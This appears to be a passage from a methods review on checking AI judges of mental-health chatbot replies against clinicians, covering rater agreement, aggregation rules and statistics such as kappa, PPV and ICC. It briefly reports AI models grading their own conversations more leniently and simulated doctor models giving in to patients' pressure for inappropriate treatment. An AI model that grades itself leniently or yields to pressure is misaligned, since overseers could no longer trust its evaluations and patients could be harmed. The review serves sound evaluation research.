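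Who the raters are also affects how well they agree. Clinicians who work for the same organisation probably share more habits of judgment than strangers do, so they are likely to agree more than clinicians across the profession would. All six VERA-MH raters worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, whereas Jafari and colleagues chose three psychiatrists who differed in specialism, theoretical approach and the patients they see.

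Before the real ratings begin, raters usually calibrate by scoring practice examples, comparing their answers and discussing the differences. This catches misreadings of the rubric. Jafari and colleagues held one 90-minute session and argue against going much further, because prolonged discussion could lead experts to adopt a shared stance, and their ratings would then measure conformity. That concern is reasonable for discussions of what good care is, but it applies much less to whether "crisis resource" includes a general helpline, which raters can settle without giving up their professional views.

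The raters then work separately, without knowing which chatbot they are reading. Bentley and colleagues gave each conversation to one psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists. They calculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback. Running agreement went from 0.81 to 0.78 to 0.77, a negligible drift. We can't tell how far the raters would have drifted without the feedback.

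Researchers should check agreement on each dimension as well as overall. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study disagreed on 34% of the conversations when rating guidance to human care, compared with 25% across all dimensions. The overall figure of 0.77 doesn't show this lower agreement, and a judge could look wrong on that dimension when the rubric is at fault.

### How the VERA-MH clinicians agreed and disagreed

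Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations on five dimensions, giving 450 verdicts with three ratings each. The clinicians were unanimous on 336 verdicts, split two to one on 113, and all differed on one. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.77.

The rubric could have inflated this figure because, when a clinician finds no suicide risk in a conversation, the form automatically marks the other four dimensions "not relevant". Two clinicians who agree that there is no risk are therefore counted as agreeing on all five dimensions. Bentley and colleagues reran the analysis without the automatic ratings, and also tried a version that treats disagreements between neighbouring categories as less serious. The results stayed between 0.76 and 0.81.

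The most common remaining disagreement was between the two ends of the scale, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The published counts imply that it affected 32 of the 450 verdicts, or 7%. The scoring rule may explain some of these cases, because a single serious item puts a dimension in the worst category. Two clinicians who differ only on whether the chatbot named a valid crisis line can therefore give opposite ratings.

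### Three psychiatrists, three outlooks

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users about ten kinds of risk, including suicidal thoughts, delusions, substance use and eating disorders. The messages varied across three levels of severity and three levels of directness. Four chatbots answered 90 messages each. The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries (how clearly the reply conveys the limits of an AI) and actionability, which gave 8,640 ratings in all.

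Pooled across the factors, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the replies. Reliability was highest for active listening and lowest for boundaries, where the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict.

Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes after the rating suggested why. The paper calls the psychiatrists A, B and C.

- **Expert A put safety first.** A began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. A reply that avoided active harm generally passed, even if it offered little help.
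- **Expert B cared most about engagement.** For B, a reply could be safe and still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again.
- **Expert C looked at cultural and social context.** A chatbot can't see how isolated a user is or whom they might turn to, and C thought it should therefore remind users that it is an AI and not a professional.

The ratings for boundaries fit this account closely. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies because hardly any contained the explicit reminder. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A rated 4.

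Other parts of the account are weaker. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the effect of a clinical philosophy from one person's habit of scoring high or low. The psychiatrists were also interviewed after they had done the ratings, so they may have made their reasons sound more coherent than they were at the time. And the paper defines 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats a high harm score as meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm scores of the three, so it's unclear whether C thought the replies were more or less harmful than the others did.

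The psychiatrists also don't seem to have judged all eight factors separately. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, which suggests that a general impression of risk drove both. Asking for more scores doesn't produce more information if raters can't tell the factors apart.

### Why one panel agreed and the other did not

The two studies used different main statistics for reliability, but both also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two raters.

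| | Bentley and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Whole conversations, up to 20 turns | Single replies |
| Topic | Suicide risk | Ten kinds of risk |
| Rubric | 30 specific items, leading to one of four ratings on five dimensions | Eight five-point scales |
| Raters | Six clinicians at one company, three per conversation | Three psychiatrists chosen for variety, all rating every reply |
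| Overall alpha | 0.77 | 0.147 |

The choice of statistic is unlikely to explain a gap this large. But the studies differ in every row of the table, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Other studies help separate the explanations.

**Single topic.** This explanation fits the evidence poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement for each kind of risk as the average distance of the ratings from their mean. That distance was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The paper's abstract lists suicide and self-harm as having the most disagreement, although its table has a marginally higher figure, 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Limiting that study to suicide would not have made its ratings reliable.

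*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Six clinicians rated 151 of its simulated conversations, and pairs of clinicians gave the same answer on 89.4% of items. This is raw agreement, which is inflated by items that almost every chatbot passes, but it still suggests that clinicians can agree across several topics when the questions are specific.

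The evidence on **question format** is better. Belli and colleagues report that breaking the rubric into a sequence of items made clinicians more consistent with one another, although they also narrowed the questions at the same time. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared narrow, case-specific items with broad ratings in a study of medical consultations, where raters ranked primary care physicians and two AI systems. In the ten scenarios that two patient actors each played, rankings based on the narrow items were moderately to very consistent between actors, with rank correlations of 0.545 to 0.915. Reliability varied more for the broad ratings, and was poor for explaining information clearly and addressing the patient's concerns.

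*K-Bench* has a similar contrast within its rubric. Clinicians agreed on 84.5% of the items about identifying a risk that was present, but on only 75.3% when they had to say how severe it was. For the severity of suicide risk, agreement dropped to 65.7%. Rating severity requires a judgment of degree, as the five-point scales in the study by Jafari and colleagues did. Suicide was among the hardest topics to grade in both studies.

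But specific criteria don't always produce strong agreement. The three clinicians who checked the *SAFE-Teen* judge used such criteria and went through two rounds of calibration, yet their alpha was only 0.55. One possible reason is the "partial" rating, which still requires clinicians to judge degree. Another is that some criteria concern emotional dependence on the chatbot, where professional standards are less settled than for suicide risk.

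Rating **whole conversations** ought to help clinicians agree, because they can see how the user reacted and whether the chatbot asked a missing question later on. Expert B said that when rating a single reply, "I might imagine a different person than you do." But the extra context does not guarantee agreement, since the clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* read whole conversations and did not always agree. Raters can also overlook more in a long transcript. To isolate the effect of rating whole conversations, researchers would need the same clinicians to rate both single replies and the conversations those replies came from, using the same rubric.

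The VERA-MH result also looks better by comparison because the raters were colleagues and the chatbots varied widely in performance. Of the ratings, 34% were "suboptimal", 31% "best practice" and 24% "high potential for harm". In the study by Jafari and colleagues, raters differed by only about half a point on average on several factors, yet the ICCs were very low, which suggests that the replies varied little in quality.

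Question format therefore has the most support. On the boundaries factor, for example, if Jafari and colleagues had asked, "Does the reply state that it comes from an AI?", experts A and C would have given the same answer almost every time. They would still have disagreed about whether a reply needs that statement. The VERA-MH rubric has a set rule for this, which rates a missing reminder as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians with A's and C's views could both apply that rule correctly even if they thought it was wrong.

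The same would happen with Nadia's conversation. All four clinicians would agree that the chatbot never asked about her sister's side and that it drafted the message, but they disagreed about how much those facts should count. With a narrow rubric, the people who write it make that decision instead of the raters, so high agreement among the raters isn't evidence that the decision was right. The VERA-MH team opened its rubric to 60 days of public comment from clinicians, developers and people with lived experience of suicidal thoughts, which at least gave them a chance to object to its choices.

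### What a narrow rubric leaves out

Narrowing a rubric also limits which conversations it can assess. Nadia's contains no sign of suicide risk, so a clinician using the VERA-MH rubric would mark all five dimensions "not relevant". Belli and colleagues chose this scope to set clear expectations for one dangerous situation, and they say that the benchmark tests safety, not whether a chatbot helps anyone. A developer who described a good VERA-MH result as evidence of good care in general would be ignoring both limits.

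Coverage can also shrink after the ratings are collected. *TherapyGym* had two people rate 20% of its dialogues and excluded two therapeutic skills on which agreement or correlation was 0.35 or lower. One was guided discovery, a central skill in cognitive behavioural therapy in which a therapist uses questions to help clients reach their own conclusions. The shortened rubric would not penalise a chatbot for lecturing its users, and if developers trained a chatbot on the remaining scores, the training would not reward guided discovery.

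*Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation* (2026) made the selection earlier, by having clinicians review the candidate items for a test of replies to anxious and depressed teenagers. The clinicians judged each item on its evidence base, objectivity and clinical importance, and the items that were kept had strong reliability. These items check whether a reply contains content that guidelines recommend, which is easier to verify than whether the advice came when the teenager could take it in.

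The items with the highest agreement may also be the least informative. The *K-Bench* clinicians agreed on 98.2% of the items for clinical judgment, but the 125 chatbot configurations on the benchmark averaged 99.8 out of 100 for it, so those items barely distinguish the chatbots. Agreement was lower, at 82.1%, on how well the chatbot explored the risk, but scores for that ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Keeping only the items with the highest agreement would have removed the part of the rubric that best distinguishes chatbots.

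Dropping an unreliable item is still sometimes right, since a reference that changes with the rater can't be used to correct an AI judge. But the team should report the omission next to the reliability figure, because dropping the item raised that figure.

### Criteria written for one conversation

A fixed rubric uses the same questions for everyone, so its questions must be either vague or narrow in coverage. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) tries to avoid this by having experts write separate criteria for each conversation. OpenAI objects that most evaluations in this field concentrate on emergencies and measure success with broad criteria fixed in advance.

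The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, a Spanish-language news report, 53.5% of them are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria for a good reply, and a third reviewed their criteria. A criterion was kept only if two experts agreed on it and none contradicted it. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on how much the behaviour would help or harm.

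For Nadia's conversation, one invented criterion might award 6 points for asking what she hopes her relationship with her sister will look like in a month. Another might deduct 8 if the AI drafts a message cutting off contact without suggesting that she wait. These are as easy to check as the VERA-MH items, but they suit a family quarrel, which the VERA-MH rubric doesn't cover.

A weakness of the method is that it drops criteria on which experts disagree. If one expert thinks the chatbot should bring up the sister's side and another thinks this would feel like a rebuke, the scores leave that criterion out, and a reader can't see where the experts disagreed. When clinicians disagree about the main question in a conversation, the remaining criteria may be the minor ones.

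The criteria also don't transfer to new conversations. MentalHealthBench grades one reply to a fixed history, as Mock and colleagues point out, so experts can prepare the criteria in advance. A judge that filters live conversations has no such criteria. MentalHealthBench can test whether a judge applies expert criteria correctly, but a judge that passes might still fail to identify what matters in a conversation no expert has read.

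Finally, OpenAI designed the benchmark, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results. Diario TI concludes that the scores are not an independent clinical validation. This is a reason for caution about the models' scores, but it matters much less for the method of writing criteria, which another team could use with its own experts and a different grader.

### What to do when clinicians still disagree

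Raters will still disagree on some verdicts however well the team prepares, and the team should find out why before deciding how to combine the ratings. A clinician who missed a sentence in the fourteenth turn will usually change the rating once someone points it out, but one who shares Expert C's view of AI disclaimers won't change it and has no reason to do so.

**Majority vote** is the simplest rule and suits items with a factual answer. Bentley and colleagues used it and let the psychologist decide the single three-way split. They built a second reference from the psychologist's ratings alone. The choice of reference made little difference, because the psychologist was the lone dissenter in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits. We would expect about 38 if each rater were equally likely to dissent.

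However, a majority vote treats a divided verdict the same as a unanimous one. In the 32 cases where one clinician saw best practice and another saw serious potential for harm, the final reference contains only a single label. If a judge agrees with the outvoted clinician, the analysis counts that as the same kind of error as missing something all three clinicians saw. Publishing the individual ratings would let readers tell these cases apart.

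**Averaging** is the equivalent for numerical scales, and it can produce a score that nobody would defend. When Expert A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average is 3, which reflects neither expert's standard. Adding raters makes the average more stable, but it is still a compromise between different standards. By the usual formula, a panel would need about nine psychiatrists like these to reach a reliability of 0.75 for the pooled ratings, and about 32 for boundaries.

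**Adjudication** means having someone review and settle split verdicts. *K-Bench* used the most common answer as the reference, and its principal investigator and a research associate checked ties and discrepancies against the transcript. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can do more, because it assumes that a correct answer exists and that discussion will uncover it. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." In a dispute like the one over boundaries, an adjudicator can only choose one side's answer.

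When clinicians disagree, a team can state whose labels it will use and then test how much its conclusions depend on that choice. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of guardrails for mental-health chatbots, two clinicians agreed beforehand that the more experienced one's label would prevail. They needed this rule for 52 items, and had disagreed about severity on 34 of them. The team also kept the other clinician's labels and recalculated every conclusion with them. Any validation of a care judge could do the same with little extra work. If a judge looks accurate against one clinician's labels and poor against the other's, the result depends on which clinician's labels the team used.

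**Keeping the spread of views** is the most far-reaching approach. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating, and that researchers record that outlook with each expert's ratings. A developer could then report that a judge matches safety-first clinicians well and engagement-centred ones badly, which is more useful than a middling score against their average. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human review.

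A filter has to either send a reply or hold it back, so a developer with a distribution of clinicians' opinions still needs a decision rule, such as holding back any reply that at least one clinician in three would call seriously harmful. That rule will block some replies that most clinicians consider good. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the user gets instead, since an abrupt refusal can also do harm. Disagreement is less of a problem when comparing chatbots, because the developer can rank them separately under each outlook. If the order stays the same, the disagreement doesn't need to be resolved.

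A reasonable policy is to use majority votes for items that raters can verify in the transcript, adjudicate only suspected rating mistakes, and keep the individual ratings when raters disagree about what good care requires. This makes the results harder to report, but it avoids using a statistical rule to settle a clinical question that nobody discussed.

### How much agreement to expect

Perfect agreement is an unrealistic standard, because psychiatrists don't reach it in their ordinary work. Jafari and colleagues cite the field trials of the DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Agreement between clinicians, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

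By this standard, the VERA-MH clinicians agreed about as well as psychiatrists do on the diagnoses they agree on most. The *SAFE-Teen* clinicians fall in the middle of the range. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, with an overall alpha of 0.147, fall below it.

The comparison with the field trials is rough. Diagnosing a patient involves gathering information as well as interpreting it, while transcript raters all read the same words. That should make the raters' task easier, so 0.77 is somewhat less impressive than it looks. But psychiatrists also have diagnostic manuals with shared definitions, revised over several editions, while no profession has yet agreed on how a chatbot should behave towards someone in distress, which should make the raters' task harder.

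Low agreement in psychiatry doesn't justify a weak reference, either. A developer may apply a judge built on doubtful ratings to thousands of conversations before anyone rechecks the ratings, whereas a clinic can revise a doubtful diagnosis as it learns more about the patient. Bentley and colleagues set their minimum for overall agreement at 0.70, which is sensible when a single verdict will count as correct. If agreement is lower, the individual ratings may still be worth keeping as a record of what clinicians think.

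Clinicians can agree closely with each other and still predict outcomes poorly. Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

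## Measuring how well the judge agrees with clinicians

Researchers check a judge against clinicians by having both grade the same conversations with the same rubric, then comparing their verdicts. Several statistics can summarise the comparison, and the same judge can look excellent on one and poor on another.

### A worked example

Suppose clinicians rate 1,000 conversations and find 50 harmful. The judge flags 60 as harmful, and the clinicians agree with 30 of those flags.

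| | Clinicians: harmful | Clinicians: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Judge: passed | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The usual statistics all come from these four counts.

| Statistic | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (correct flags + correct passes) ÷ all conversations | (30 + 920) ÷ 1,000 = 95% |
| Kappa | (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | (0.95 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) = 0.52 |
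| Sensitivity | correct flags ÷ all harmful conversations | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Specificity | correct passes ÷ all harmless conversations | 920 ÷ 950 = 96.8% |
| Positive predictive value | correct flags ÷ all flags | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 95% of conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would do equally well, because 950 of the 1,000 conversations are harmless. Kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. The judge flags 6% of conversations and the clinicians flag 5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both flag 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of conversations and both pass 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3%, so they would agree on 89.6% by chance. The actual agreement is 5.4 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 10.4, which gives a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0 for a judge that never flagged anything.

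Kappa combines missed harm and false alarms in one number, although they have different consequences. A filter built on this judge would let through 20 of the 50 harmful conversations, because the judge's sensitivity is 60%, and half of the conversations it stopped would be harmless, because the positive predictive value is 50%. A developer should therefore report sensitivity and positive predictive value alongside kappa.

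### How the mix of conversations changes the results

Raw agreement, kappa and positive predictive value all depend on how common harm is in the test set. The table shows one judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity throughout, on three different test sets.

| Share of harmful conversations | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.5% | 0.24 | 16% |
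| 5% | 95.0% | 0.52 | 50% |
| 50% | 78.4% | 0.57 | 95% |

Developers often fill a test set with difficult conversations because a judge needs to be tested on harmful examples. But if half the test conversations are harmful and only 1% of real ones are, a judge whose flags were right 95% of the time in testing will have about five out of six flags wrong in real use.

Sensitivity doesn't depend on the mix in this way, but a developer can raise it just by making the judge stricter. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could detect medical replies that left out information a patient needed. One judge, Llama 3.3, caught 27% of the incomplete replies in a set drawn from HealthBench, and 68% after the researchers added rated examples and an instruction to look for omissions.

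The improvement came from flagging more replies of every kind. The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete reply gets a worse score than a randomly chosen complete one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Llama's AUC was 0.65 before the change and 0.64 after it, so the judge had not become better at telling incomplete replies from complete ones.

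Across three models, several rubrics and two datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. However, the three models were not the strongest available in 2026. The reference verdicts for the HealthBench replies also came from GPT-4.1 applying clinicians' written criteria, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be GPT-4.1's errors instead.

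### Correcting the judge's flag rate

In the worked example, the judge flags 6% of conversations but only 5% are harmful. The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, corrects for this:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.06 + 0.9684 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.9684 − 1) = 0.0284 ÷ 0.5684, or 5%. The formula had to return 5% here because its inputs came from the same 1,000 conversations. It is useful when the judge grades conversations that no clinician has read.

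If the judge flags 9% of another chatbot's conversations, the formula puts the true rate at 10.3%. The second chatbot's rate is 1.5 times the first's before correction (9% against 6%) and about twice the first's after it (10.3% against 5%). An imperfect judge makes the difference between chatbots look smaller because it misses some of the harm and adds false alarms to both.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how accurately the judge's error rates were estimated. In the example, the sensitivity of 60% comes from 50 harmful conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. That uncertainty alone means the second chatbot's true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 14%. The formula can also give impossible negative rates. If the judge flagged 3% of a chatbot's conversations, the estimate would be slightly below zero, because false alarms alone should produce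 a flag rate of about 3.2%.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every chatbot, which may not be true. When Bentley and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, its chance-corrected agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the gap is large enough to justify having clinicians rate some conversations from each chatbot being compared. Even a perfect correction adjusts only the overall rate and doesn't show which of the judge's flags are false, so it helps with comparing chatbots but not with filtering replies.

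### Judges that give scores

When a judge gives scores, the right statistic depends on how the developer will use them. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures only whether the judge puts replies in the same order as the clinicians, which is enough for choosing the better of two chatbots. If a score has to mean the same thing whether it comes from the judge or a clinician, for example because a filter passes everything above 4, the developer needs an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement. An ICC for consistency ignores a constant difference between the judge's scores and the clinicians' but, unlike a rank correlation, depends on whether the gaps between replies are similar in size.

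Badawi and colleagues illustrate the difference with five sources of replies. Experts give them average scores of 2.1, 2.8, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.1, and the judge gives every one 0.8 more. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1. To calculate the ICCs, researchers divide the variation in the scores into three parts: differences between the sources (MSR), differences between the raters' overall levels (MSC), and what is left over (MSE). With *k* raters and *n* sources, the formulas are:

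consistency = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) ÷ (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) ÷ n)

In this case MSR is 1.214, MSC is 1.6 and MSE is 0. Consistency is therefore 1, while absolute agreement is 1.214 ÷ (1.214 + 0.64), or about 0.65.

The real judges that Badawi and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. The researchers' set of ratings, MentalAlign-70k, covers 1,000 conversations, each with ten replies that experts and judges scored on seven qualities. Three of the qualities, with ranges across the four judges, show how much the results varied.

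| Quality | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

Badawi and colleagues suggest that calibration can correct a consistent bias such as the inflated empathy scores. Subtracting GPT-4o's average excess of 0.82 points would make its average empathy score match the experts', but it would improve the scores for single replies much less. GPT-4o's average was 4.78 out of 5, so if it gave whole-number scores, at least three-quarters of the replies must have received a 5. The subtraction turns all of those into 4.18, whether the experts gave them a 5 or a 3. The published errors imply that GPT-4o's scores for single replies would still typically be off by about 0.85 points.

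For safety, the judges' average scores were close to the experts', but the judges didn't reliably rank the chatbots in the same order. They may be bad at recognising unsafe replies. The chatbots may also have been too similar to rank reliably, because the experts' average safety scores only ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 across the nine chatbots, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, and small errors could change the order. The data can't show how the judges would do on a set with many unsafe replies, which is what a developer most needs to know.

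Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, found that an AI judge gave higher scores than mental health professionals but ranked a chatbot and human therapists in the same order. They took moments from real therapy sessions in German and compared the therapists' replies with ones GPT-5.2 generated. Eleven professionals rated ten pairs of replies without knowing which was which, and OpenAI's o3-mini judged the same pairs. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professionals gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 and the therapists 3.52, while the judge gave them 6.65 and 4.47. If a developer had required an average of at least 6, the chatbot would have passed on the judge's scores but failed on the professionals'.

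The judge scored most leniently on avoiding counterproductive content. It gave all ten of GPT-5.2's replies a perfect 7, while the professionals' average was 5.10.

On the five measures, the judge's scores correlated with the professionals' at 0.72 to 0.86, which Kamber and colleagues take as evidence that the judge is reliable for ranking. But these correlations appear to cover all 20 replies together, ten from GPT-5.2 and ten from therapists. If the professionals had preferred every GPT-5.2 reply to every therapist's reply, a judge that gave all GPT-5.2 replies one score and all therapist replies a lower one would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with them. The sources would not have been hard to tell apart, since GPT-5.2's replies in the full study averaged 84 words and the therapists' 30. The result is good evidence that the judge and the professionals preferred the same source, but weak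 evidence that they would agree on which of two GPT-5.2 replies was better.

### Comparing the judge with a single clinician

Clinicians disagree with one another, so a fair test is whether the judge agrees with the panel as well as one of the panel's own members does. In a leave-one-out comparison, researchers set one clinician aside and count how often that clinician matches the majority verdict of the others. They repeat this for each clinician, average the results, and compare that average with how often the judge matches the majority.

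*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* made this comparison with six clinicians and 100 posts from people seeking support on Reddit. For each post, the clinicians chose between a reply from a base model and one from a version trained on therapeutic principles. The judge was GPT-5, which played 50 simulated patients and took their majority vote. Leaving out posts on which the clinicians' votes were tied, the results were:

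| Question | Judge matches the clinicians' majority | One clinician matches the others' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is safer? | 71.6% | 80.0% |
| Which reply is better overall? | 70.3% | 65.5% |

In the comparison of overall preference, the judge chose the trained model's reply on every post, so its 70.3% agreement is just how often the clinicians' majority preferred that model. A judge that always named the trained model without reading the replies would have got the same score, and would also seem to have outperformed a typical clinician. This result was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected the 100 posts to reflect the judge's earlier verdicts, which almost always favoured the trained model.

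Kappa for overall preference is therefore zero. The researchers regard this as a flaw in kappa, which can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, and they also report Gwet's AC1. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement in such cases and is about 0.60 on these figures. But kappa seems the better guide here, because the judge's verdicts provide no information about which posts are exceptions, although they support the claim that the trained model is usually better.

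The clinicians' agreement with one another is also a low standard for the judge to meet. Corrected for chance and including ties, it was only 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference. The comparison slightly favours the judge too, because the judge was matched against the majority of all six clinicians, which should be a little more stable than the majority of five used for each clinician. Researchers can remove this advantage by comparing the judge with each group of five in turn.

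The same difficulty affects a larger study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Its framework, SIM-VAIL, simulates users with vulnerabilities such as psychosis or depression, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how concerning a chatbot's behaviour is. Twenty-seven doctors recruited online rated 375 of the exchanges. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores for the same exchange correlated at only 0.41.

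Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgment. That is true for the doctors in their study, but those doctors agreed poorly with one another (ICC 0.31), and none of the ten who reported a specialty was a psychiatrist. The judge agreed much better with a psychiatrist who rated 270 whole conversations (ICC 0.73), although this psychiatrist was the study's first author and had helped to write the user profiles and choose the risks the judge looked for. A judge should pass the leave-one-out test, but passing means little unless the clinicians agree reasonably well with one another.

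### Errors that an overall figure can hide

**The judge never uses one of its categories.** In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient pressed for a scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advise against. A panel of three judges then sorted each conversation by majority vote into one of four categories: the doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused inappropriately, or avoided the question. Two physicians independently sorted 95 of the conversations. On whether the doctor gave in, the panel's kappa was 0.957 with one physician and 0.936 with the other, at least as high as the physicians' kappa with each other (0.936).

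But the panel never chose "avoided the question", which the two physicians chose for 5.3% and 10.5% of conversations. It recorded more appropriate refusals than either physician, so it probably counted some doctors' evasions as appropriate refusals. A developer who looked only at the main kappa would miss this.

The voting rule caused the problem. One of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, put 7.4% of the conversations in the avoidance category, but the other two never used it, so they outvoted Gemini every time. A majority vote can therefore miss something that one judge detects. It also doesn't always improve overall agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Three judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus. Their majority vote had 0.74, which was no better than the best judge, though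 voting did protect the researchers from relying on the worst.

**Judges and clinicians can reach the same verdict for different reasons.** DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons that judges and clinicians gave when both considered a medical reply incomplete. The judge and clinician named the same main omission in only 24.6% of these cases. Their reasons overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. For one reply about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was missing advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make it unsafe.

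A statistic based on verdicts counts this as full agreement. That may not matter for ranking chatbots, but it does if a system rewrites replies to fix the problems the judge flagged, because the rewrites would add the judge's warnings and still leave out the clinician's. These percentages are approximate, since GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test, also determined whether the reasons matched. Different reasons don't always mean the judge is wrong. The judge's reason in the pregnancy example seems medically sensible, and two clinicians might also have named different omissions.

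**Leniency towards its own replies.** Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models rate the same 357 conversations, each with one of those four models as the chatbot. On the scale from 1 to 10, models rated their own behaviour an average of 0.9 points less concerning than the other three did. A model that is lenient with every chatbot would also be lenient with itself, but this effect largely cancels out in the average because all four models both gave and received ratings.

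The comparison is with other judges, not clinicians, so it can't show whose scores were more accurate. Still, it is a good reason not to let a model grade itself, especially when its scores feed into its own training. The researchers avoided self-grading in their main analysis. They found no general leniency towards other models from the same developer, although the results differed between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

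### The VERA-MH judge

The judge that Bentley and colleagues tested for VERA-MH is one of the better-supported examples of a judge agreeing with clinicians. It filled in the same 30-item form as the clinicians for the same 90 conversations about suicide risk. With GPT-4o as the judge, chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.87). Agreement was between 0.77 and 0.82 for three other models, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

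Most raters will agree more with a majority verdict than with individual colleagues, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one person's. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict can therefore exceed the clinicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.77, without the judge being better than a clinician. Bentley and colleagues also ran a fairer test by adding the judge to the clinicians as an extra rater. Agreement across the group changed from 0.77 to 0.76, so the judge fitted in about as well as another clinician would have. This is a meaningful standard because these clinicians agreed well with one another, unlike the doctors in the SIM-VAIL study.

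Overall, the judge, GPT-4o, was too harsh as often as it was too lenient, but the balance varied by topic. It tended to be harsher than the clinicians about how chatbots guided users to human care, and more lenient about whether the chatbots asked directly about suicidal thoughts. In 10% of their ratings, the clinicians gave the worst rating because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental illness, but the judge did so in only one of the 90 conversations.

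Agreement was also higher when users were at imminent risk or spoke openly about it than when they were at lower risk or disclosed it less clearly. The groups were small, but the pattern is worrying because a chatbot most needs checking when users only hint at risk.

Serious failures were also much more common in the test set than they should be with a good chatbot. When GPT-4o gave the worst rating, an individual clinician agreed about 82% of the time. If it had the same error rates on a much safer chatbot, where only one verdict in 100 deserved the worst rating, only about 12% of its worst ratings would be correct. The judge could still be useful for picking out that chatbot's conversations for a human to read, but not for blocking its replies automatically.

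### When the judge and the clinicians are both wrong

All these statistics treat the clinicians' verdicts as correct. Suppose 10 of the 950 conversations that clinicians passed in the worked example actually harmed the user. Each one the judge also passed would count as a correct verdict, and each one it flagged would count as a false alarm. The closer a judge comes to perfect agreement, the more closely it reproduces the clinicians' mistakes as well as their good judgments.

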